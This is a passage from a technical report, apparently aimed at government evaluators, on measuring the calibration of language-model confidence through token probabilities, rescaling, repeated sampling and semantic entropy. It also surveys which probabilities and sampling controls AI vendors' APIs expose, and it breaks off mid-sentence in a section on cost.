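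| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

The "after" figures are for the chat format in which people normally use these models. Average ECE rose by almost 16 points, of which the chat format accounts for under three and post-training itself for the rest. P(True) was also worse calibrated after post-training in all six models. Tao and colleagues found the opposite for Qwen3, using different questions and methods, so the direction of the effect may depend on how the evaluator reads the confidence. The evidence that post-training harms calibration is fairly strong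 when confidence is read from the probability of a multiple-choice answer's letter.

How closely scores crowd together matters when setting a threshold, such as sending every answer below 0.95 to a human analyst. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, tested nine models on yes-or-no questions, but only Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini came with token probabilities. Between 65% and 94% of those two models' token scores were above 0.99, depending on the model and the test. The researchers are independent and the sample is small, but the pattern fits the other results.

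The standard repair, called temperature scaling, applies a temperature to the finished score. For a yes-or-no answer the evaluator converts the score $p$ to log-odds, divides by a constant $T$ and converts back:

$$p' = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The evaluator chooses the $T$ that fits best on questions with known answers. With $T = 4$, a score of 0.999 becomes 0.85 and a score of 0.99 becomes 0.76. Rescaling keeps all scores in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change and any wrong answers that ranked among the right ones remain there.

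Sun and colleagues fitted values of $T$ between 1.9 and 6.8. These are all above 1, as was Kadavath and colleagues' 2.5, so the scores look like those of a better-calibrated model running at too low a temperature. Rescaling let operators automate more answers if they had to choose from a fixed set of thresholds, but it would not have helped those who could set the threshold at any exact value. Before rescaling, an operator who tolerated 5% errors and had a fixed set of thresholds could automate at most 5% of GPT-4o-mini's answers, because almost all the scores fell between the last few thresholds. After rescaling, the share was 63–75%.

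With more than two possible answers, the order can shift somewhat, because the rescaled score of the top answer also depends on how the remaining probability divides among the others.

### Scoring the whole response

When a model works through a problem before answering, the answer's own tokens carry little information about its confidence, but the tokens of the working might carry more. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematics. It is evidently a fuller version of *On Calibration of Modern Language Models*, which is listed at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference and has a nearly identical abstract. The study covers five open-weight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of maths problems (GSM8K, SVAMP and the harder GSMHard), for 15 pairings of model and problem set.

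The researchers computed four scores from a single pass, using the token probabilities the model had already produced while answering. The scores were the arithmetic and geometric means, each taken over the answer's tokens alone and over the whole response. The arithmetic mean had a lower ECE over the whole response than over the answer alone in all 15 pairings, and the geometric mean did in 14.

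The answer-only scores of the two Qwen3 models are clearly crowded near 1. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, solved 81.0% of GSMHard, and its answer-only score had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.190. This equals its error rate, which is what the ECE would be if every score were 1. For both Qwen3 models, the ECE was within 0.001 of the error rate on all three problem sets.

The average token probability starts out the same for right and wrong solutions, then drifts up over the response for those that end in a correct answer and down for the others. The geometric mean did better than the arithmetic mean on GSMHard, probably because it reacts more strongly to a few improbable tokens. Neither was reliable there. Llama-3.1-8B got 35% of GSMHard right, and its best single-pass score had an ECE of 0.320. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, a 2025 paper on training models to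 be more confident, the confidence of the final-answer tokens also correlated only weakly with accuracy, while the confidence of the last part of the response correlated more strongly.

Ma and colleagues also tried two multi-pass scores, which require the model to process text again. P(True) was sometimes better than the answer-only scores and sometimes no better. Asking its true-or-false question directly after the original response, instead of in a new prompt, gave similar calibration and cut the extra tokens by 88%. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network over several passes and measures how much the answer's token probabilities vary. It had the lowest ECE on GSMHard for all five models, but it requires the model's weights, and the researchers had to tune it separately for each pairing.

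Response length can distort confidence scores based on token probabilities. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tested a popular score that averages token confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and keeps the lowest average. A small open reasoning model produced 16 workings-out for each of 500 maths problems. Ranking these by length alone did as well as ranking them by the score, or better. After accounting for length, the study found that the score gave no information about correctness. One likely reason is that a longer text has more windows and so more chances of a low average. Averaging over the whole response avoids this fault, but an evaluator who does so should still check that the average beats a count of tokens.

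All these scores improve with recalibration on questions whose answers are known. The most flexible method in the study, isotonic regression, fits a rising curve from score to accuracy, and fifty questions were often enough. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard, isotonic regression cut the ECE of the answer-only average from 0.622 to 0.064. When nearly every score is close to 1, however, the curve can do little more than replace them all with the model's overall accuracy, which produces another case like Model C.

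The curves also transfer badly. A curve fitted to Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K lowered the model's ECE on GSMHard by 0.209, but one fitted on GSMHard raised it on GSM8K by 0.189. A curve fitted to Qwen3-4B raised Llama's ECE on GSM8K by 0.458. An evaluator would therefore need to fit the curve on questions similar in kind and difficulty to the agency's own, and refit it for each new model.

### Weighting the digits of a stated figure

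Token probabilities can also refine the confidence a model states. When a model writes "95%", the evaluator normally takes the figure at face value. Merdjanovska and colleagues instead use the probability the model gave to each of the ten digits in both places:

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,\bigl(10\,q_1(d) + q_2(d)\bigr)$$

Here $q_1(d)$ is the probability of the digit $d$ in the tens place and $q_2(d)$ is its probability in the units place. Suppose the model wrote 95, with probability 0.8 on 9 and 0.2 on 8 in the tens place, and 0.7 on 5 and 0.3 on 0 in the units place. The tens contribute 88 and the units 3.5, so the weighted confidence is 91.5%.

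The formula treats the two digits as independent, but they are not. The units probabilities hold only for a number that begins with 9, and the model might have distributed them differently after an 8. An API normally returns probabilities only along the path the model took, so an exact result would need a further pass for each possible tens digit. The researchers accept the approximation because the tens digit largely determines the result.

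The method was developed because stated confidence figures bunch together. On a test of 872 film-review sentences, Qwen3-32B gave only eight different figures, and more than half of them were exactly 95%. Weighting the digits raised the number of distinct values per test from at most 12 to at least 630. To reach 98% accuracy on the film reviews, an operator had to reject 39.7% of the answers with the plain figures and 28.1% with the weighted ones.

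Averaged over the four tasks, with the model answering directly, the AUROC was 0.670 for the weighted figures, 0.661 for the plain ones and 0.623 for the token score of the label. The ECE was nearly the same for the weighted figures (0.234) as for the plain ones (0.235). The method therefore gives finer thresholds and slightly better ranking, but the model remains as overconfident as before. The method also requires a vendor that returns token probabilities. Amazon's Bedrock service, through which the researchers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did not return them, so for that model they could report only stated confidence and repeated-sampling results.

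## What vendors let a government evaluator see

Merdjanovska and colleagues got no token probabilities for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and evaluators now can't get them for most of the leading closed models. As of November 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic returns token probabilities for its most capable model, and Google has withdrawn them from its Gemini 3 models. An evaluator with only API access therefore can't compute most of the scores in the previous section for the systems an agency is most likely to buy.

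Vendors have also restricted other controls, including temperature. When a vendor fixes the temperature, evaluators can't adjust how much repeated answers vary, which limits what their agreement can show. Most vendors also hide the model's reasoning or replace it with a summary. Some have removed prefill, which lets the caller write the first words of a reply for the model to continue. If an evaluator starts the reply to the Pacific Fleet question with "The correct option is", the next token is almost certain to be a letter rather than an opening such as "Certainly". An evaluator can also use prefill to paste in completed reasoning and see which answer follows.

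The table shows what each vendor allows. A dash means that the vendor's documents leave the point open.

| Models | Token probabilities | Adjustable temperature | Working-out | Prefill | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No | Summary (documented for earlier models) | – | Nov 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Request allowed only with reasoning off | Only with reasoning off | Summary (documented for earlier models) | – | Nov 2026 |
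| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | No | No | Summary (documented for Fable 5) | No | Nov 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No | No | Summary on request | No | Nov 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | Yes | Summary | No | Nov 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | Yes | Summary | Yes | Nov 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon | – | – | Summary | – | Nov 2026 |
| Gemini 3 to 3.8 | No | Yes, in one user's requests | Summary | – | Aug 2026 |
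| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, by one user's report | – | Summary | – | Aug 2026 |
| Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 | Apparently not | Apparently yes | Encrypted | – | 2026 |

These fields changed several times in 2025 and 2026, and some interfaces accept a setting without applying it. An evaluator should send a test request before designing a study around any entry.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers moving to the GPT-6 models, tells developers to remove every request for token probabilities unless reasoning effort is set to "none". Reasoning effort controls how long a model works on a problem before it answers. The same rule applies to temperature and a related setting called top_p, which stops the software from picking the least likely tokens. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer "none", but GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, and the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol don't.

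OpenAI allows the request for those three models, but the guide doesn't confirm that the probabilities come back. Tests of earlier models show why an evaluator should check. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user tested four models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. All four returned the probability of the token the model had chosen, but only if the request named the right field. A request that asked only for alternatives succeeded but returned no probabilities. Correctly formed requests for two or more alternatives worked on GPT-5.1 but caused a server error on the other three. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed. The user who started the thread said that the same request to GPT-5.2 had worked until a few days earlier.

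An evaluator who sees only the probability of each chosen token can compute the product or geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, but not the scores that compare options. In the Pacific Fleet example, the evaluator would see 0.72 for A but not the total probability of all the options, so they couldn't compute the score of 0.90. They couldn't compute P(True) either, because it requires the probabilities of both "True" and "False".

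If the three GPT-6 models do return probabilities, those probabilities may come from a setting that an agency doesn't use. GPT-6.1 Terra runs at "medium" effort by default, and OpenAI recommends starting there. If an intelligence agency runs Terra at "medium" but its evaluator measures token scores at "none", the evaluator is scoring answers that the model wrote without reasoning first. Those answers and their accuracy may differ from what analysts see, and Merdjanovska and colleagues' results for Qwen3-32B suggest that the difference can be large. Token scores at "none" are therefore good evidence only for an agency that also runs its tool at "none".

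OpenAI's restriction goes back to its first reasoning model, o1-preview, according to a participant in another forum thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*. The developer who opened that thread had used token probabilities to judge how far to trust answers based on retrieved documents, and lost access to them when moving from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini. The same participant suspects that even the older models' probabilities came from a separate calculation that concealed some tokens. Nobody in the thread offers evidence for this, but an evaluator outside the company can't see how the vendor produced the figures it reports.

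Evaluators can partly check a vendor's reported probabilities if the API allows a temperature of 1. If the API reports a probability of 0.90 for option A, 200 fresh requests should return A about 180 times, and usually between 172 and 188. A count far outside that range would mean that the model's replies aren't drawn with the reported probability. The check costs little when answers are a single token long, and evaluators should probably run it before using any vendor's probabilities.

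### Anthropic

Anthropic's documents give no sign that the company ever offered token probabilities. It runs an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software. In September 2025, Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)* listed the token-probability field there as "Ignored", and *OpenAI SDK compatibility* listed it the same way a year later. Anthropic warns in the later document that most unsupported fields produce no error, so a script that asks Claude for token probabilities will run normally but collect none.

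Anthropic removed control over sampling in 2026, starting with Claude Opus 4.7. According to *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a Chinese edition of Anthropic's compatibility page, Claude 4.7 and later models return an error for any temperature below 1 or any top_p other than the default of 0.99. The interface also lowers temperatures above 1 to 1, so 1 is the only temperature left. The English edition from October 2026 still listed temperatures from 0 to 1 as available and didn't mention the newer models.

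A reseller can hide the change. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many vendors' models, silently ignores temperature for Claude Opus 4.7, according to its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. An evaluator who sets the temperature to 0 gets an error message from Anthropic's own API, but through OpenRouter gets answers sampled at Anthropic's setting and may report them as answers at temperature 0.

Anthropic removed prefill earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and older models accept it, but Sonnet models from version 4.6 onward return an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*. For classification, Anthropic suggests a fixed list of permitted values instead. This prevents extra words such as "Certainly" in the answer, but it doesn't let the evaluator insert reasoning and see how the model continues.

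Anthropic also limits what callers see of the model's reasoning. *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* states that those two models never return their raw reasoning. The caller gets a readable summary or, by default, an empty field. Claude Sonnet 5.5 likewise leaves the text out unless the caller asks for a summary. Anthropic's filters may also decline requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the reply. Evaluators who want a model to explain how it arrived at a confidence figure should count these refusals, since each one removes a question from the sample.

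Reasoning is always on in Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has a setting that turns it off, but as with OpenAI's "none", results obtained with reasoning off apply only to tools that also run with it off.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* describes two further conditions that affect an evaluation of Claude Fable 5.2. Callers can have the API send a declined request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5. In a calibration study this would mix the answers of two models, so the evaluator should leave this option off. Anthropic also requires 30-day data retention unless it expressly authorises an exception. A defence ministry whose test questions reveal its concerns has to decide whether it can accept that.

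Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has verified, for example through its Cyber Verification Program. Mythos 5.2 has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2 and the same limits on temperature and prefill, so a verified government team doesn't get a fuller interface.

### Google

Google opened this kind of access and then closed it within about a year. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced in July 2025 that developers could get token probabilities on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, for the chosen token and up to 20 alternatives at each position. In its worked example, Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot." The log probabilities are −0.0214 for "Neutral" (about 98%), −4.8219 for "Positive" (about 0.8%) and −5.6293 for "Negative" (about 0.4%). Dong, who works in developer relations at Google, recommended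 accepting an answer only above a threshold such as 90% and sending close calls to a person, which is the kind of use a government evaluator would have in mind.

The preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro also returned these figures at first. Developers then reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests had begun to fail with the message "Logprobs is not supported for this model". One guessed that the models were about to leave preview, and another wrote that Gemini 2.5 had also stopped returning the figures.

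In August 2026 a forum user, J_Kvt, reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned token probabilities but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash didn't, and asked whether this was a fault or a decision. Someone who appeared to be Google staff replied that the interface was working as intended and that Google no longer returned token probabilities for 3.X models. The reply gave no reason and didn't answer the user's question about future models.

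It is therefore unclear whether Gemini 4 offers token probabilities. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) cover the release of Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon in November 2026. The entries list token limits, reasoning levels, file types and prices, but don't mention token probabilities. An evaluator could find out by sending one request to each model.

Even if Gemini 4 returns token probabilities, the model will usually have reasoned before answering. Google Cloud's *Berpikir*, the Indonesian edition of its guide to reasoning models, says callers can switch reasoning off only on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Gemini 4 models also reject the lowest reasoning level, "MINIMAL". Google adds that a model may answer some requests without reasoning even when reasoning is on. An evaluator's sample could therefore mix replies with and without reasoning,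 and their confidence figures might behave differently. Each reply includes a count of reasoning tokens, so the evaluator can separate the two groups.

### Grok, Mistral and the cloud resellers

Grok is the model family of xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXSI in its documentation. As late as June 2026, callers could run Grok 4.3 without reasoning, according to xAI's *Model Capabilities*. They can't do this with Grok 4.5, 4.6 or 4.7, according to the newer version of that page, SpaceXSI's *Model Capabilities*. Callers receive the reasoning only in encrypted form, which they can pass along to continue a conversation but can't read.

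Grok's API seems to accept requests for token probabilities but return none, though the evidence is limited. In Google Cloud's *Reasoning for Grok Models*, a sample reply from Grok 4.1 has an empty field for token probabilities, but the sample request didn't ask for them. Temperature may still be adjustable. TanStack, which makes software for web developers, publishes example code that sets it to 0.7 for Grok 4.7, but the example doesn't show whether the setting has any effect.

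The French developer Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so what its own API returns matters little for those models. Open-weight models are also useful as a reference when testing closed ones.

Many agencies reach a model through a cloud company rather than its developer. Microsoft, for example, sells OpenAI's models on Azure. As of May 2026, Microsoft's guide to reasoning models describes the reasoning tokens as hidden and offers summaries, but doesn't guarantee one for every request. Microsoft also warns that trying to extract the raw reasoning by other means may break its acceptable use policy and lead to restricted or suspended access. A government team that tests models by attacking them should get written permission first.

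The same model can also have different interfaces on different clouds. With Claude Fable 5.2, for instance, Amazon's Bedrock accepts an older computer-control tool that Anthropic's own API rejects. Documentation for the commercial clouds is therefore weak evidence about the separate government clouds that Microsoft and Amazon run, which may not offer the same models or fields. The evaluator has to test the endpoint the agency will use.

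### The reasons for withholding

Vendors have given almost no public reasons for these limits. Google's reply to J_Kvt gave none. Users of OpenAI's API report an error message that token probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", which states the rule without a reason. Anthropic documents the removal of sampling settings as a change that developers have to make, but doesn't explain it.

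Protecting its watermark may be one reason Anthropic removed the temperature and top_p settings from its newer models. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 has added a watermark to its text since November 2026, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the text as machine-made. The watermark may be missing from replies where the caller has changed temperature or top_p, a problem the newer models avoid because they don't allow those changes. Anthropic doesn't connect the two facts, and it removed the settings months before this note, so the link is only a guess.

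Outsiders most often raise the concern of copying, because a competitor can train an imitation far more efficiently on a model's detailed probabilities than on its text alone. Anthropic clearly worries about imitation in general, since its filters on Claude Sonnet 5.5 can decline requests that might help someone develop a competing model. Only the vendors can say whether this also explains the missing token probabilities.

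Vendors could also argue that customers who saw 0.99 next to every answer from a reasoning model might trust the answers too much, although none seems to have made this argument publicly. That is a fair reason to leave the figure out of a product, but a weak reason to withhold it from an evaluator who knows what it measures.

### Government channels

Governments can also get access to models outside the public API. In the United States, the main route is through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reported that CAISI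 has since renegotiated these to match the Trump administration's priorities.

The agreements let the government test models before and after release. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which matters for military planning and intelligence because the questions may be secret.

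Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. A model that refuses fewer questions about weapons or targets gives a study of confidence fewer missing answers. But removing safeguards can involve changing the model's post-training, which can also change its calibration, so a calibration result for the unguarded version may not hold for the version that analysts use. An evaluator with access to both should run at least a shared set of harmless questions on each and compare the results.

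In its announcement, NIST neither promises nor rules out access to token probabilities or weights, so CAISI may have more than API access. An evaluator in a classified facility might use a model that the vendor has installed there and see every token probability. The facility might instead run the vendor's standard software, with the same fields missing as on the public service. Officials who commission a study should ask CAISI which of these applies, because it determines which confidence signals the study can use.

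The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute also tests models before release, under voluntary arrangements with developers. As in the American case, pre-release access gives an evaluator more time and sometimes a less restricted model, but it does not determine which fields the interface returns.

Embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside the laboratory, may get deeper access. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. They could in principle have the laboratory's staff compute any score described so far. How much they may see, and how much of it they may report to a government, will depend on the terms.

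Defence ministries also have bargaining power as customers. MeriTalk mentions recent Pentagon deals with major technology firms without describing their technical terms. A ministry could settle the questions in this section in a purchase contract, since a vendor that won't open its API to everyone may still agree to supply a few fields to one large buyer. The contract would have to name the exact model version and reasoning effort, because token probabilities available only at "none" are of little use to an agency that runs the model at "high". It should also require notice before the vendor removes a field, since the developers who used Gemini 3 for classification learned of the change from an error message.

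### How deep access needs to go

Researchers who study audits mostly want more access than an API gives. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that an auditor who can see a model's weights and internal activations can attack it more strongly, interpret it more thoroughly and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. They think technical, physical and legal safeguards can keep the security risks of this access small. Charnock and colleagues, who proposed the access levels described earlier, also argue that limited access raises the risk of an evaluator missing a dangerous ability. They expect that vendors can manage most of the security and staffing problems that deeper access creates.

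Vendors' first concern about deeper access is theft of the weights. A thief would have the whole model, without filters, and the vendor could not take it back. Each additional person or machine with access adds some risk of this. Deeper access also takes engineers' time, often in the weeks before a release, when they are busiest. And a vendor can fairly ask what evaluators would do with the extra data in a given audit.

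That last question matters most here because the research on audits is largely about dangerous abilities, and measuring calibration is a narrower problem. A calibration study needs the model's replies, the confidence figures and the outcomes. An API supplies the replies and the confidence figures. The outcomes come from the evaluator's own records, and internal access to the model can't replace them.

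Internal access can still improve the confidence figure. The probe in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, but it ranked the forecasts hardly any better. An evaluator with enough past results might therefore come close to matching the probe by recalibrating the stated figures from an API. The probe helps most when past results are scarce or the new questions differ from the old ones, although it also needs questions with known answers for training and could fail on unfamiliar ones.

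API-only access has two other, less obvious weaknesses. The evaluator can't confirm that the API serves the same model from week to week, so a two-month study may measure two models. The usual precaution is to repeat a fixed set of questions at intervals and look for changes in the answers. The vendor also sees every question. An agency that submits 500 questions about one country's air defences reveals its interest in them to the vendor, and the questions may be useless for later tests if they end up in training data. Running the model in a classified facility would solve both problems, even without access to the model's internals.

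For measuring confidence, the case for giving evaluators a model's weights is weak. There is a much stronger case for giving them a few more figures with each answer, because this would be little burden on the vendor and some of the figures would give evaluators information that the text doesn't.

### What vendors could supply short of the weights

At a minimum, vendors could share the probabilities of the answer's tokens and nothing about the model's reasoning. Even that would exceed the minimum access that *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends. For a model that answers directly, it would fully restore the token score, especially if the vendor included the alternatives at the token that decides the answer.

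For a reasoning model it would add less than one might expect. Take the two brigades from the previous section, where the model's overall probability of naming the 4th Brigade was about 0.69. An evaluator who asks the question $K$ times can estimate the overall probability in two ways. One is to count how often the answer is "4th Brigade". The other is to average the answer's probability over the runs:

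$$\hat{p}(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(a \mid x, r_k)$$

Here $r_k$ is the hidden working-out in run $k$. Both estimates are right on average, but the second varies less because it leaves out the randomness of picking the final token. For the brigades, the variance of a single run falls only from 0.212 to 0.201. Nearly all the variance comes from which working-out the model happens to write, and the answer's probability gives no information about the ones it didn't write. So an evaluator of a reasoning model who can repeat the question many times loses little when the vendor withholds the answer's token probabilities.

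The token probabilities of the hidden reasoning are a greater loss, because whole-response averages did much better in Ma and colleagues' tests. A vendor could compute such an average itself and return it as a single number with each reply, without showing any of the hidden text. That number would be of very little use to someone trying to copy the model. The evaluator would also need the length of the response to check for the distortion that Mallappa found. Microsoft and Google already report the number of reasoning tokens.

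A vendor worried about its model being copied might round probabilities to two decimal places. But most token scores are so close to 1 that they would become 0.99 or 1.00, erasing the small differences that temperature scaling spreads out. Rounding the log-odds would be better. These are 4.6 for a score of 0.99 and 6.9 for one of 0.999, so they would still be easy to tell apart when rounded to the nearest half, and the vendor would reveal no more digits than before.

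A vendor could also run the scoring itself. The evaluator would send the questions, and the vendor would run each one on the deployed model a set number of times, at the effort setting the agency uses. For each run it would return the answer, the stated confidence, the average over the whole response and the number of tokens. The evaluator should keep the answer key. If the vendor had the key, it could return only the ECE, and the agency would have to trust the vendor's binning and grading. With a row for each run, the agency can compute every measure itself and recalibrate on its own questions.

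Vendor-run scoring requires some trust, because the vendor could, in theory, use a better model or more effort than the customer will get. The agency can guard against this by also sending a random sample of the questions through its ordinary account and comparing the answers. If the two sets differ in accuracy by more than chance would explain, the vendor's scores don't describe the tool the agency will use.

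A vendor willing to go further could train a probe on the model's activations and return the probe's score with each answer. Evaluators could also ask for prefill on a restricted account, so that they could fix one chain of reasoning and test the answers that follow it. The vendor's ordinary staff can't see classified questions, so cleared personnel would have to run the scoring for those inside the government's own facility, which would again depend on the agreements that CAISI and its counterparts negotiate.

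## Confidence from agreement among repeated answers

An evaluator can measure answer agreement even when a vendor returns only text. The evaluator sends the same question n times, groups the answers by meaning, and uses the share in the largest group as the measure of confidence. Each request needs a new conversation, because a model may just repeat earlier answers that are in its context.

### What the share estimates

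Each fresh call draws a new working-out and then an answer, so the share of calls that give an answer estimates the model's overall probability of it, which was about 0.69 for the 4th Brigade in the garrison example:

$$\hat{s}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[a_k \equiv a] \;\approx\; p(a \mid x)$$

Here $a_k$ is the answer in call $k$, the bracket is 1 if that answer means the same as $a$ and 0 otherwise, and $p(a \mid x)$ includes every wording of $a$ and every line of reasoning that leads to it. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) used this estimate with 20 sampled answers per question and found that it tracked accuracy closely but was generally too high.

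Tests on real models confirm that the token score of a single run does not show disagreement between runs. Bahuguna (2026, *When Self-Consistency Backfires*) ran the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B 64 times on each of 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test. The model reasoned in writing before it chose an option. Even when a run went against the majority answer for that question, the model typically gave its chosen letter odds of more than 700 million to one over the next-best letter.

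Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found something similar across eight open-weight models. The spread of eight repeated answers separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.88, depending on the model. The AUROC for uncertainty at the answer's own tokens was erratic, ranging from 0.39 to 0.80 within a single model, depending on the test.

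The share of the largest group tends to be slightly too high, because the evaluator chooses that group after counting. If a model were evenly split between two answers, the larger group's share would average 59% with 20 calls and 69% with five. To avoid this, the evaluator can fix the answer first, normally the one the analyst received, and count how many further calls match it. The confidence then also describes the answer the analyst received, so a reply of "9th Brigade" gets about 0.31 and not 0.69.

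### Grouping answers by meaning

With multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, a short script can do the grouping. Free text needs a judge, because "The fleet is based in Vladivostok" and "Its headquarters are at Vladivostok" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, gave this approach its best-known form. They sampled ten answers to each question and put two answers in the same group if each entailed the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. A general language model or a smaller tool built for the purpose judged the entailment. They then computed the entropy over the groups:

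$$H = -\sum_{j} \hat{s}_j \log \hat{s}_j$$

Here $\hat{s}_j$ is the share of answers in group $j$. Semantic entropy is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing and rises as their meanings vary more. Ten answers that split 8–2 have an entropy of 0.50, and ten that split 8–1–1 have 0.64, although the agreement is 0.8 in both cases.

Their main version weighted the groups by token probabilities. GPT-4's API didn't return token probabilities at the time, so they also tested the version above, which needs only the answers. It did about as well. An evaluator of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would have to use this version. Over 30 pairings of open-weight models and question sets, semantic entropy identified wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning. Those models are old now, but Althoubi's figures for newer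 ones are at least as good.

The share of answers that match one fixed answer is more convenient than entropy for a calibration study. Entropy isn't a probability, so an evaluator must fit a curve from entropy to accuracy before computing an expected calibration error (ECE). The share also needs fewer judgments, since checking 20 answers against one fixed answer takes 20 comparisons and checking every pair takes 190.

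The right grouping depends on the question. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The method put them in separate groups, and so flagged a correct answer as doubtful. "In March" and "on 3 March" belong in the same group if the question asks for the month of an exercise, but not if it asks for the day. An evaluator should therefore write the grouping rule for each question before seeing any answers, and have a person check a sample of the groupings.

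Often another model sorts the answers. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) describes a test that took up to 20 samples per question and used a separate Mistral model to match each reply to one of the options or to none. The sorting model sees every answer, so an agency with sensitive questions should run an open-weight model on its own machines.

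Evaluators also need a rule for refusals and empty replies. Suppose 20 calls produce 15 matching answers, one different answer and four refusals. The agreement is 0.94 if the evaluator drops the refusals and 0.75 if the evaluator counts them against the answer. Either choice is defensible, but the evaluator has to choose before running the test and report how many replies contained no answer.

### Sampling error

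An agreement figure from a limited number of calls is itself uncertain. If the true share is $p$, the standard error of the estimate from $n$ calls is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The formula gives zero when every answer is the same, although a few more calls might still produce a different one. In that case the evaluator can calculate an upper limit on the dissent rate $d$, the chance that a call gives some other answer. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of $d$ that would give a 5% chance of no dissent in $n$ calls, found by solving $(1-d)^n = 0.05$.

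| Calls per question | Standard error at a true share of 0.8 | Dissent rate still possible after identical answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.13 | 26% |
| 20 | 0.09 | 14% |
| 50 | 0.06 | 6% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 3% |

Suppose an agency sends every answer with agreement below 0.9 to a human analyst. A question whose true agreement is 0.8 should go to the analyst, but with 20 calls there is about a 21% chance that the measured agreement will be 0.9 or more and the analyst won't see it. With 100 calls the chance is under 1%.

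Sampling error matters much less for the test as a whole. On average it adds $p(1-p)/n$ to a question's Brier score. With a true share of 0.8 and 20 calls, that is 0.008, about a tenth of the gap between Models A and B in the worked example. Twenty calls are therefore enough to judge whether agreement is calibrated over a few hundred questions, but too few to give a reliable figure for any one question.

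Many questions need fewer calls because the model's results don't vary. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, the model answered each training question 50 times, and 61% of the answers were to questions it got right every time or never.

### The cost of repeated calls

A test of 400 questions with 20 calls each takes 8,000 calls. Vendors charge for input and output tokens at different rates, so the cost is

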